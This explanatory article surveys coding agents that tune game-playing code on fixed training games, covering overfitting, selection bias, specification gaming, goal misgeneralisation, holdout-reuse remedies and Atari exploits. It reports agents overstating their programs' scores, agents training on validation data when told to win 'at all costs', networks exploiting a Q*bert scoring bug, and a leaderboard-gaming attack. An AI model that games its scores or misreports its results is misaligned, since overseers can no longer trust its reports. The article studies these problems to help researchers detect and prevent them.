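# Game-playing agents that tune their own code on fixed training games: high scores, specification gaming and generalisation

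## What the agent does, and what its score can fail to show

A *coding agent* is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps. Researchers have begun to apply such agents to games. The agent writes a program, tries it on a fixed set of games, studies the failures, changes the program and tries again, without retraining a neural network. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a program of this kind that reached the maximum score in the Atari game Breakout, and *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) describes others that beat every built-in StarCraft II opponent that doesn't cheat.

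An agent's *training games* are the fixed games, levels or seeds on which it tests and revises its code. (A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in one instance of a game, so that anyone can repeat it exactly.) The agent optimises its score on the training games, which is called a *proxy score* because it stands in for what the designers want. Usually they want a program that also plays well on games the agent has never seen. A rising proxy score is consistent with such a program, but equally consistent with one that fits those particular training games or exploits the way the software counts points.

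### The tuning loop

Weng maintains EnvPool, a package of game environments, and wanted a cheap way to check that the games in it behaved correctly. The first request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was simply for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. The low score taught Weng little. The agent might have misunderstood what the buttons do, misread the screen, set up the evaluation wrongly or chosen a poor strategy. Weng then asked for a whole cycle of experiments, which runs roughly as follows:

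1. The agent tries out the actions and records what each one changes in the game.
2. It writes code that reads the state of play (where the ball is, where the paddle is) and code that chooses a move.
3. It runs full games and logs the score, the number of steps, the settings and a note on what it was trying.
4. It looks for the cause of failures in the logs, in video replays and in the moves just before play went wrong.
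5. It edits the code: a new rule, a changed constant, sometimes a different structure altogether.
6. It runs the games again. After a new best score it simplifies the code, checks that the score has not dropped, and keeps the new version. Otherwise the old version stands.

The last step varies from one loop to another. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches on ordinary programming tasks. Linear builds each version on the one before and hands over the last. Autoresearch also builds versions in sequence, but remembers the one with the best score on the visible tests. AIDE grows a tree of versions and extends the most promising branch. Huang and Xiao leave this step to the agent, which has no stated budget and no clock, and the result is whatever is in the program file when the session ends.

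When the loop keeps the best version, a changed program replaces the current one if it scores higher on the training games. Scores on other games don't affect the decision.

### What the agent may edit

In one kind of experiment, the agent edits a *code policy*, a program that chooses the moves in a game without calling a language model. Huang and Xiao's agents start with a description of the game, a raw interface for observations and actions, and an empty file, and they finish writing the program before it is tested.

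In the other kind, the language model itself plays, and the loop edits its *harness*, which is the prompts, memory, tools and code that turn the model into an agent. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the agent after *t* rounds as A_t = (B, H_t), where the model B is fixed and only the harness H changes. After each new training game, the agent may revise its harness using the feedback. If it proposes several candidates, the benchmark runs them on that same game, and a selection rule picks one or keeps the existing harness. The agent is not allowed to open the benchmark's own code or start games by itself.

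A third possibility is to update the model's parameters. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this route as slower but more stable, and edits to the harness (which they call the "scaffold") as faster and easier to reverse. The loops discussed here do not update the parameters.

The choice affects how easily an outsider can check the result. Anyone who reads a code policy can find a list of stored moves in it. In a harness, the same information might be stored in a memory file as advice that looks much like a genuine lesson ("in the third level, take the second turning on the left").

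### Four programs with a perfect score

Suppose a maze game has five training levels, each with fixed walls. The player starts at the left edge and has 200 moves to reach the exit in the top right corner. A seed supplies random numbers, which a program may use to choose a turning when it has no reason to prefer one. Many games also generate the layout from the seed, but this one keeps them separate so that a tester can change either one alone. The designers want a program that can find the exit of a maze, and the proxy score is the share of levels in which the player reaches the exit. The agent could produce any of four programs that score 100% but aren't what the designers want.

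The route-storing program holds five lists of moves. It recognises a level by its walls and replays the matching list. This is *overfitting*, which means fitting features of the training games that do not recur in held-out variants. A *held-out variant* is a seed, level, difficulty, rule change or game that the agent could not use while tuning. For example, Xu and colleagues generate each instance from a game, a difficulty and a seed, and a tester can vary any of the three.

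The route-storing program fails on new levels because it has no list of moves for them. Its *generalisation gap*, the score on the training games minus the score on held-out variants, is about 100 percentage points. Testing it with new seeds on the five old levels would not reveal this, because the program makes no random choices. Weng reports a real case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. One run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 compound moves on a single seed, almost regardless of what was on the screen. Weng warns against treating it as a general policy for the game.

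**Luck.** The lucky program turns at random at every junction. It reaches the exit in time on about half of its attempts at any level, so its chance of a perfect record over five levels is about 1 in 32. An agent that tries a hundred slightly different programs of this sort and keeps the best will very probably end up with one that has a perfect record. This is *selection bias*, the inflation of a score that comes from picking the best of many noisy results. If the chosen program is run again on the same five levels with new random seeds, it should score about 50%.

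Agents often skip this check. Huang and Xiao wrote a private roguelike (a dungeon game with randomly generated levels) for their study, and in 65 of the 91 sessions that the agent itself ended, the final round of tests contained no seed that was new to the agent. This does not by itself show that the programs' scores were due to luck. The scores that agents measured during development were not consistently higher than the same programs' scores on a hidden exam. Of the medians for each combination of model and settings, ten were above the exam result and ten were below. However, the agents tended to overstate their programs' performance in their final claims.

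The bug-exploiting program never leaves the start. The scorer counts a level as solved when the player's coordinates equal the exit's, and a bug sets both to zero when the game is restarted in the middle of a move. The program restarts during its first move, so the scorer records a win. This is *specification gaming*, also called *reward hacking*, which means meeting the stated objective without achieving the outcome the designers intended.

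Testing on new levels and seeds won't expose the bug, because it is present in all of them. The designers need an independent scoring program that replays the recorded moves and checks that the player walked to the exit. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give several cases from real experiments in *Specification gaming*, including a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute the fault to assumptions about the simulator that the designer probably never thought about, which is also why a designer who rereads the scoring code may miss it.

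*Goal misgeneralisation* is keeping one's skills in a new situation but pursuing a goal other than the intended one. The corner-seeking program reads the walls, computes the shortest path and follows it without a mistake, but it always heads for the top right corner, where the exit has always been, and never looks for the exit itself. It fails when somebody moves the exit. New levels from the same designers would not reveal this, because the exit would again be in the corner and the program would again score 100%.

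*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this behaviour in a neural network. The researchers trained it on machine-generated mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They found the same with a coin in the platform game CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on such mazes cannot correct the fault. It calls a level *distinguishing* if a player who pursues the substitute goal perfectly can still fall short on the true one. None of the five training levels is distinguishing, so tuning on them never penalises the corner-seeking program. A few distinguishing levels may not be enough either, because training never finds the exact optimum.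 The paper proves that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that the training tolerates, a policy with the wrong goal can still pass as good enough.

Both studies trained neural networks, but a program written by a coding agent may be able to fail in the same way. Langosco and colleagues note that a network needs varied training levels to acquire robust skills, and otherwise tends to memorise sequences of actions. A network trained on five mazes would probably memorise the routes. A coding agent, however, can write a shortest-path routine from general knowledge of programming, and so might arrive at the corner-seeking program after five levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy example to show that the failure does not require a neural network. In the example, a flight-booking assistant searches for weights on price, stops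 and night travel that reproduce a customer's past choices. Many sets of weights fit, and the assistant happens to settle on one that favours expensive night flights.

The expected scores, with a sound maze-solver for comparison, are:

| Program | Original test | New levels | Fresh seeds, old levels | Independent scorer, old runs | Old levels, moved exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound maze-solver | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
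| Route-storing | 100% | near 0% | 100% | 100% | near 0% |
| Lucky | 100% | about 50% | about 50% | 100% | about 50% |
| Bug-exploiting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Corner-seeking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | near 0% |

The obvious re-test is to run the programs on new levels, but the bug-exploiting and corner-seeking programs both get full marks on it. A re-test can only reveal a program's dependence on something that the re-test changes. A failure does not always identify the cause either. The route-storing and corner-seeking programs both fail when the exit moves, and telling them apart requires new levels with the exit in its usual place. Real programs are also less clear-cut than these four, since one program may combine a stored opening, a constant that happened to work well on the training seeds, and some sound play.

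### Does overfitting count as specification gaming?

Researchers would agree that the bug-exploiting program is an example of specification gaming. They disagree about whether the term also covers the route-storing program. This matters when reading results, because some studies report overfitting as reward hacking.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The stored routes meet this definition if the stated objective was the score on these five levels and the designers wanted general skill at mazes. The article supports this broad reading with the example of a student who gets the right answers by copying another's homework, without learning the material. It also includes the choice of training environment, as well as the reward, in "task specification". By that standard,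 five unchanging levels are a poor specification of "solve mazes", and the stored routes exploit that flaw.

Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" in the wide sense. They give a coding agent a written specification and visible tests that check features one at a time, and hold back other tests that combine the features. They define the *reward hacking gap* as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. The term covers both a 2,900-line "compiler" that looks up the known test inputs in a table and programs whose features work alone but fail together. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* likewise applies the term to gains on visible evaluations that don't improve performance on hidden tasks.

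Shah and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the 2020 article, define specification gaming more narrowly, as cases where the feedback is incorrect because it gives the highest score to behaviour the designers do not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct on everything the agent has seen but is consistent with more than one goal. The restart bug involves incorrect feedback, but the stored routes do not, since the player did reach the exit in all five levels and the scorer recorded this correctly. Under these definitions, the route-storing program is an ordinary failure to generalise. It does not count as goal misgeneralisation because Shah and colleagues exclude programs that simply break, and this one shows no skill on a new maze.

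The disagreement is about whether the choice of games is part of the objective. Shah and colleagues keep the scoring rule and the training data separate, while Krakovna and colleagues include both in the specification. This wide reading fits the 2020 definition, but it also makes the corner-seeking program a case of specification gaming, because the designers chose to leave the exit in the corner. The contrast with goal misgeneralisation then largely disappears.

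A gap between two test scores is a poor way to detect gaming in the narrow sense. The bug-exploiting program has no gap if the same faulty scorer marks both sets of levels, while the lucky program has a gap of about 50 points although it exploits nothing. In *SpecBench*, the written specification already requires the features to work in combination, so a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has violated the specification. Whether it met "the literal specification" depends on whether one takes the visible tests or the written specification as the objective.

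Whether a stored route or a loophole counts as a failure can also depend on the designers' purpose. Huang and Xiao tell their agents that the exam will use unseen instances, so an agent that stored routes there would miss the stated objective, which would be overfitting on either reading. Weng began by looking for repeatable programs that take little compute and drive a game into informative states, as a check on the game software, and a stored route may be exactly right for that. Krakovna and colleagues similarly accept loopholes in research on learning algorithms, where Atari games are used to test whether an algorithm can achieve a given objective by any means.

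The narrow usage helps the designers of the maze game, who want general skill, because it separates faults that need different repairs. Correcting the scorer addresses the restart bug and adding many more mazes addresses the stored routes, but neither repair fixes the other fault.

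## Why choosing among many programs on the same games inflates the score

The size of the selection bias depends mainly on how many programs an agent compares and how many games it tests each one on.

### The best of a hundred equal programs

The measured score of program i is X_i = θ_i + ε_i, where θ_i is its true skill (the score it would average over an unlimited number of games) and ε_i is the error from playing only a few. This error averages zero for a program chosen in advance, but it is positive on average for the program with the highest score, because a lucky error helps a program rank first.

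Suppose that k programs all have the same true skill, and that their errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The winner's score then exceeds its true skill by M, the largest of the k errors. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tε_1)] + … + E[e^(tε_k)] = k·e^(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards (Jensen's inequality). The next holds because e^(tM) is one of the terms in the sum and all the others are positive. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k). If the errors are independent, the expected excess slowly approaches this value as k grows. For 100 programs, the formula gives 3.03σ, while the exact figure is 2.51σ.

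In a game that a program either wins or loses, the standard error of its measured win rate is σ = √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true win rate and n is the number of independent seeds. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many seeds.

If 100 programs each have a true win rate of 50%, then on 20 seeds σ is 11.2 percentage points and the best program appears to win about 50 + 2.51 × 11.2 = 78% of its games. (The cruder formula gives 84%. Win counts are not exactly normal, and a calculation with coin flips gives 77%.) On 500 seeds, σ falls to 2.2 points and the best program appears to win about 56%. In both cases, the chosen program should win about half of its games on new seeds. The table uses the normal approximation to give the best program's expected score for other numbers of programs and seeds.

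| Programs tried | 20 seeds | 100 seeds | 500 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 58% | 53% |
| 100 | 78% | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 66% | 57% |

The number of seeds affects the inflation more than the number of programs does. With 20 seeds, trying 1,000 programs instead of 100 adds about 8 points to it, while testing 100 programs on 100 seeds instead of 20 removes about 15.

The 78% assumes that the programs' errors are independent. In a tuning loop they rarely are, since each version is an edit of an earlier one and all of them may play the same seeds. If one of those seeds is easy, most versions benefit. Luck that all the programs share raises every score equally, so it doesn't help any of them win the comparison. If the errors of any two programs have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the best of 100 programs on 20 seeds appears to win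 about 64%. But if the 20 seeds are easier than average, all 100 scores are still too high, and only new seeds will reveal it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a related proof by Mania and colleagues (2019), in which the guarantee for a reused test set improves when the candidate models mostly agree in their predictions.

### How far to discount the winner

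Real programs differ in skill, so a high score is partly earned. Suppose that true win rates vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, again following a normal distribution. The best estimate of a program's true skill, given its score x, is then

μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] · (x − μ).

The fraction in brackets is the share of a program's measured lead over the average that we should expect to be real. If the average win rate is 50% and τ is 5 points, then on 20 seeds τ² is 25 and σ² is 125, so only a sixth of the lead is real. The top scorer among 100 programs would score about 81%, but its true win rate would be about 55%. On 500 seeds the fraction is five sixths, and the top scorer would score about 64% with a true win rate of about 61%. The highest true win rate among the 100 programs is between 62% and 63%, so the program chosen on 500 seeds is nearly as good as the best one. The program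 chosen on 20 seeds is still better than average, but most of the available improvement is missed.

Whatever scores highest on one noisy test will tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if it didn't exploit any flaw in the test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is also the statistical form of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

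The number of programs tried does not appear in the formula. Trying more programs makes a score of 81% more likely to turn up, but if μ and τ are right, it does not change the estimated true score of a program that gets 81%. The variance of the scores in an agent's own log should be about τ² + σ², so subtracting the known σ² gives an estimate of τ². This estimate is rough for a tuning loop, because later versions are usually better than earlier ones. The method also fails for a program that exploits a bug, since its high score does not come from luck.

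### When each edit depends on earlier scores

So far we have treated the 100 programs as if the agent wrote them all before testing any. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard guarantee for such a fixed list, which is that the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). The likely error therefore grows only with √(ln k / n), even if the list is very long.

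A tuning agent writes each program after seeing the scores of the previous ones. Those scores carry information about the seeds used, so the new program is not independent of the games used to test it, and the guarantee does not apply. Blum and Hardt use an attack on a competition leaderboard to show how much this can inflate a score. The attacker submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers to n hidden questions, keeps the lists that scored at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score that exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n).

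The same trick would work on games. Suppose a single left-or-right choice decides each game, and a program can recognise the seed and store a choice for it. If an agent tested 1,000 programs with random choices on 500 seeds, the best would win about 57% of those games. A majority vote of the programs that scored above 50% would win about 79% of them, but still only half of the games on new seeds.

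An analyst can inflate a score this way in good faith. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a common way of building a classifier. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the holdout set. The holdout set failed to reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

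Cawley and Talbot (2010) described the problem for model selection, where a researcher compares settings of a learning algorithm and keeps the best. As Bertran and colleagues summarise their argument, a criterion such as cross-validation (testing on each part of the data in turn after training on the rest) has variance as well as bias. Choosing the settings that score highest therefore partly selects for noise, even if the criterion is right on average. The resulting overfitting can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms that researchers want to measure. The same objection applies to a comparison between two game-playing agents if one of them tried many more versions on the same seeds.

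### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of the classic remedies require a tester who keeps a second set of games hidden from the agent and limits what the agent learns about them. In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, the agent may do whatever it likes with its training games. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers questions about the hidden ones. Applied to win rates, it works as follows:

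1. The tester sets a threshold T (0.04, for example) and a budget B, which is the number of times the algorithm may report overfitting.
2. The agent submits a program, and the tester computes its win rate on the training games and on the hidden games.
3. If the two rates differ by less than T plus a little random noise, the tester returns the training rate. The agent knew this number already, and learns only that it is about right.
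4. If they differ by more, the tester returns the hidden rate with random noise added, and subtracts one from B.
5. When B reaches zero, the tester stops answering.

The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single hidden game, a property called differential privacy, so a program built from the answers cannot fit individual games closely. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the agent has submitted B programs that overfit the training games. The number of hidden games needed grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, so the agent can ask a great many. It grows faster with B, which is a drawback if nearly every version of the agent overfits its training games.

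In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. But they used a higher-risk setting than the proof allows, and they say the proof's constants are not meant for direct use. With those constants, the formula requires about 14 million hidden games for 100 programs, a tolerance of 10 points, a budget of ten and 95% confidence.

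Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where only the leading score has to be accurate. The tester chooses a step size η and keeps a record score. When a new program beats the record by more than η, the tester rounds its score to a multiple of η and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise the tester repeats the old record and reveals nothing else about the program.

A win rate cannot rise by η more than about 1/η times, so all the agent learns about the hidden games is a short history of when the record rose and to what value. There are few enough possible histories that the fixed-list guarantee can cover every program the agent might submit in any of them. For a suitable η, the published record is very likely to be within about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true skill of the best program so far, up to a constant factor, however the agent chooses its programs. Blum and Hardt also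 prove that no method can do better than about √(ln k / n), even on a fixed list.

Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the agent learns only whether each submission set a new record. With 5,000 hidden examples, 50 submissions and at most seven records, their formula guarantees that the seventh record is within 4.7 percentage points of the true score, at 95% confidence across all the records. The same formula gives a margin of about 15 points with 500 hidden games and 74 points with 20, which is too wide to be useful. Running many agents side by side weakens the protection further if they share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples the Ladder needs rises in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

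A loop that keeps a new version only when it beats the old one somewhat resembles the Ladder, but the agents described earlier learn far more about their training games than the Ladder would allow, because they also read logs, exact scores and replays. Either remedy would therefore have to protect a separate set of games.

### Image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions

These results led researchers to expect trouble on machine learning's public test sets, which many teams had reused for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. However, the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded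 to more than a point on the new one. If the gains had come from fitting the old test set, the newer models should have lost most of their lead. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examines 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to solve prediction problems. Kaggle scores each submission on a public part of the test set during the competition and uses a private part for the final ranking, so the difference between the two scores measures overfitting to the public part. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were close, typically differing by less than 1% even among the top tenth of submissions.

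The size of the test sets partly explains this. The most popular accuracy competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. With those numbers, σ√(2 ln k) is less than half a percentage point, so ordinary selection bias would have been almost undetectable. With that many submissions, Blum and Hardt's voting attack could have added about eight points on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. The Kaggle evidence is therefore reassuring about how people adapt to feedback, but we can learn little from it about selection on a small test.

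The exceptions are closer to a game-playing agent's situation. One competition had only 90 public test examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat both as outliers because a very small test set makes scores noisier and easier to overfit. The competition with seven people resembles a test that uses 1,000 seeds on five fixed levels, because the extra seeds reduce the effect of luck on each level's score but don't add any levels.

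The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests two reasons why reusing the holdout did less harm than the theory allows. Models tend to make similar predictions, and researchers publish a model only if it clearly improves on earlier ones. Blum and Hardt had noted that an analyst who uses the holdout only to check for a clear improvement is in effect running the Ladder algorithm.

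Results for automatic tuning are more mixed. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed earlier experiments in which software searched for good settings of learning algorithms. In about 60% of runs, the final configuration generalised at least as well as any the search had found earlier. According to Bertran and colleagues, the loss in the other runs was usually mild, but occasionally the search picked settings that generalised worse than the defaults.

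### Research agents that select by validation score

AI research agents work much like agents that tune their own game-playing code, because they too write code, read a score and revise. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 22 Kaggle competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark. The agents searched for up to 24 hours, guided by cross-validation scores, and the researchers counted how often the final program would have won a medal. Picking each final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The researchers call this systematic overfitting, but the comparison exaggerates it. Picking by test score introduces its own selection bias, because the same score then chooses the program and awards the medal. It would look better even if the validation scores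 were as accurate as scores on that much data can be.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, looked for the cause. They first let agents split the data and report scores themselves. As in earlier work, results on the test set peaked early in the search and then got worse. They then fixed one split for all programs, hid the answers, and scored every program outside the agent's control. The decline disappeared. After 24 hours the agents stood on average at the 72nd percentile of the human leaderboard, against the 57th with self-reported scores. After 72 hours the figures were the 76th and the 56th. (The paper's text puts the gains slightly lower than its table of results, at 13.0 and 18.4 points.)

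Hambardzumyan and colleagues also set aside data for choosing the final program, but this made little difference compared with choosing on the data that had guided the search. They conclude that lucky splits and faulty evaluations had misled the earlier agents, and that the agents had not memorised the data. In one case, a bug in the evaluation code produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search.

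When each program is scored on its own random split, the search favours programs that drew lucky splits, which is a form of selection bias. If all programs are scored on a common split, they share much of that luck, and the shared part does not affect which program ranks higher. The experiment changed several things at once, though, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the common split and how much from taking the scoring away from the agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

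Bertran and colleagues found still less overfitting. Their agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, built models for eight datasets with validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. The agents saw their scores but not the validation examples. Over up to several hundred rounds, validation scores stayed close to scores on data that the agents never used. Replacing the exact score with the one-bit Ladder did no harm on any of the eight datasets, so the agents did not need the score's fine detail, where noise could mislead them. The researchers also compressed each improved strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. A prompt that short can hold little about the peculiarities of a validation set, yet the new agent matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases.

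They then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added errors to its labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was now more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Many of the agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents given a 128-token description reproduced none of these 38 inflated results.

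The finding that repeated testing caused little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle thus extends to research agents when the hidden test is large, the scoring is fixed, and the agent sees only its scores. It does not extend to agents that run their own evaluations on shifting data, or that can inspect the examples and are pushed to exploit them. An agent that tunes a game program on 20 seeds has a much smaller test than any in Bertran and colleagues' study, and it can watch a replay of every game it lost. Its situation is closer to the stress test, although it may not have been told to win by any means. Even so, the development scores in Huang and Xiao's study were not consistently inflated.

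## Atari agents that memorised routes or exploited bugs

A stored list of moves earns the same points again only if the game unfolds in the same way. Games did so for years in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the most widely used test for game-playing agents. The ALE lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, through an emulator (software that imitates the console). The console had no source of random numbers, and the ALE starts every game from an identical state, so in the original version the same joystick movements always produced the same screens and score.

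*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes closed-loop play, in which the agent chooses each move in response to the game, from open-loop play, in which it runs through a fixed sequence whatever the screen shows. The paper cites two 2015 studies in which memorised sequences matched the best scores of the time. The 86-move route in Montezuma's Revenge that Weng reports is a recent example of nearly open-loop play.

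The learning methods in the 2017 and 2018 experiments are now dated, but the games are still in use. A coding agent that tunes a program on a repeatable game can go wrong in the same ways.

### The Brute

To show how far memory alone could go, Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of everything that has happened in its games so far. Each point in the tree is a history, meaning the full list of actions and screens since the start. In a repeatable game the screens add nothing to this list, because the actions already determine them. The Brute works as follows:

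1. It starts a game and follows the most valuable path in its tree.
2. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. It does this less often at points that it has visited many times, so most of the searching happens further along the path.
3. When the game ends, it adds the new actions to the tree, with the points that each one earned.
4. It works backwards from the end of the game and updates the value of every action on the way. The value of action a after history h is q(h, a) = r + max_b q(h′, b), where r is the number of points the action earned, h′ is the history that results, and b ranges over the actions already tried from there.
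5. It starts again from the beginning with the updated tree.

The Brute needs to try an action only once to learn its result, because the result never changes. It can also count on earning q points from a position, because it has already earned them there and can repeat the same moves. The search is crude, but Machado and colleagues argue that it suits Atari games, where single actions usually matter little.

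The table compares the Brute with two learning methods on five games. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate from the pixels how many points each action will lead to. Sarsa(λ) makes similar estimates with a simpler formula based on hand-designed features of the screen. Each method played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games of training. The "sticky" columns come from a second experiment with added randomness.

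| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without the added randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as either learner in Space Invaders and also won in Asterix. It did badly in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross the whole road before it earns a point. The Brute did even better in an earlier comparison that measured scores differently, beating the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

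### Sticky actions

As a remedy, Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions*, which make the controls slightly unreliable. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one.

An agent might replay a stored sequence of 100 actions, each lasting one frame and different from the one before. The game carries out each action on time with probability 0.75. The chance that the first ten all go through on time is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, and for all 100 it is 0.75^100, about 3 in 10 trillion. On average, only three actions go through before the game first repeats the previous action.

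In the experiments, each action lasted five frames, which weakened the disturbance. A new action starts k frames late with probability 0.75 × 0.25^k, an average delay of a third of a frame, and about one in a thousand never takes effect. The delays don't accumulate, because every action still has its own five frames. But about 25 of the 100 actions start late, so the player's position drifts.

Suppose the player moves one pixel per frame and the sequence alternates between left and right. Each frame of delay puts the player two pixels out of position, alternately to the left and right, so the errors partly cancel. The variance of one delay is 0.444, so after 100 actions the standard deviation of the player's position is 2 × √(100 × 0.444), or about 13 pixels on a screen 160 pixels wide. An agent can correct such an error if it watches the screen, but not if it replays a stored sequence.

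Sticky actions are a weak test of very short routes. Repeating an action has no effect if the next action would have been the same, so the chance of an exact replay depends on how many times the route changes action. A route with only five changes has a 24% chance of an exact replay, and in some games a route may still work if an action comes a frame or two late. A full game in these experiments could last 18,000 frames, or 3,600 actions, and few routes of that length would still work with sticky actions.

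Machado and colleagues retrained the agents with sticky actions. The Brute's scores fell by 62% to 96% in four of the games and to zero in Freeway, because almost every new game soon left the branches the Brute had recorded. Sarsa(λ) lost at most 19%, and DQN's scores changed by between −11% and +2%, so their original scores depended little on memorised sequences.

A common alternative was to make the agent wait for a random number of frames before it could move. This defeats a single stored route, but once the wait is over the game is as repeatable as before. With a wait of up to 30 frames there are 31 possible starts, and an agent that could tell them apart could store a route for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule, and that the wait has no effect in Freeway. They also considered replacing some actions with random ones, but that would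 be unfair in a game like Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, the player can guard against such a jump by releasing the joystick before landing near the edge.

Sticky actions change only the timing of moves, so the layout, colours, enemy behaviour and rules stay as they were in training. In the maze game described earlier, a program with a map of each of the five levels could return to its route after every unintended move, so it would pass a test with sticky actions but still fail on a sixth maze.

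### The Q\*bert bug

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that needs only the final score of each game. Each round, the strategy made 798 copies of the current network, randomly changed each copy's 1.7 million weights, and had each copy play one game. A weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies became the next network. Because each copy played only once, selection could favour copies that scored well by luck.

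In Q\*bert the researchers found two unusual strategies. One network collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could repeat this indefinitely.

Another network finished the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit without the game moving on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe this as a bug in the game but did not know why it happened.

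The network triggered the bug in only some of its games. The researchers tested it in 30 games, each starting after a random wait of up to 30 steps, and it scored low in 22 of them. Their best training run on Q\*bert averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. The next-best run averaged 16,673. Judged by these averages, the first network looks about 16 times better, but it scored far below its own average in most of its games.

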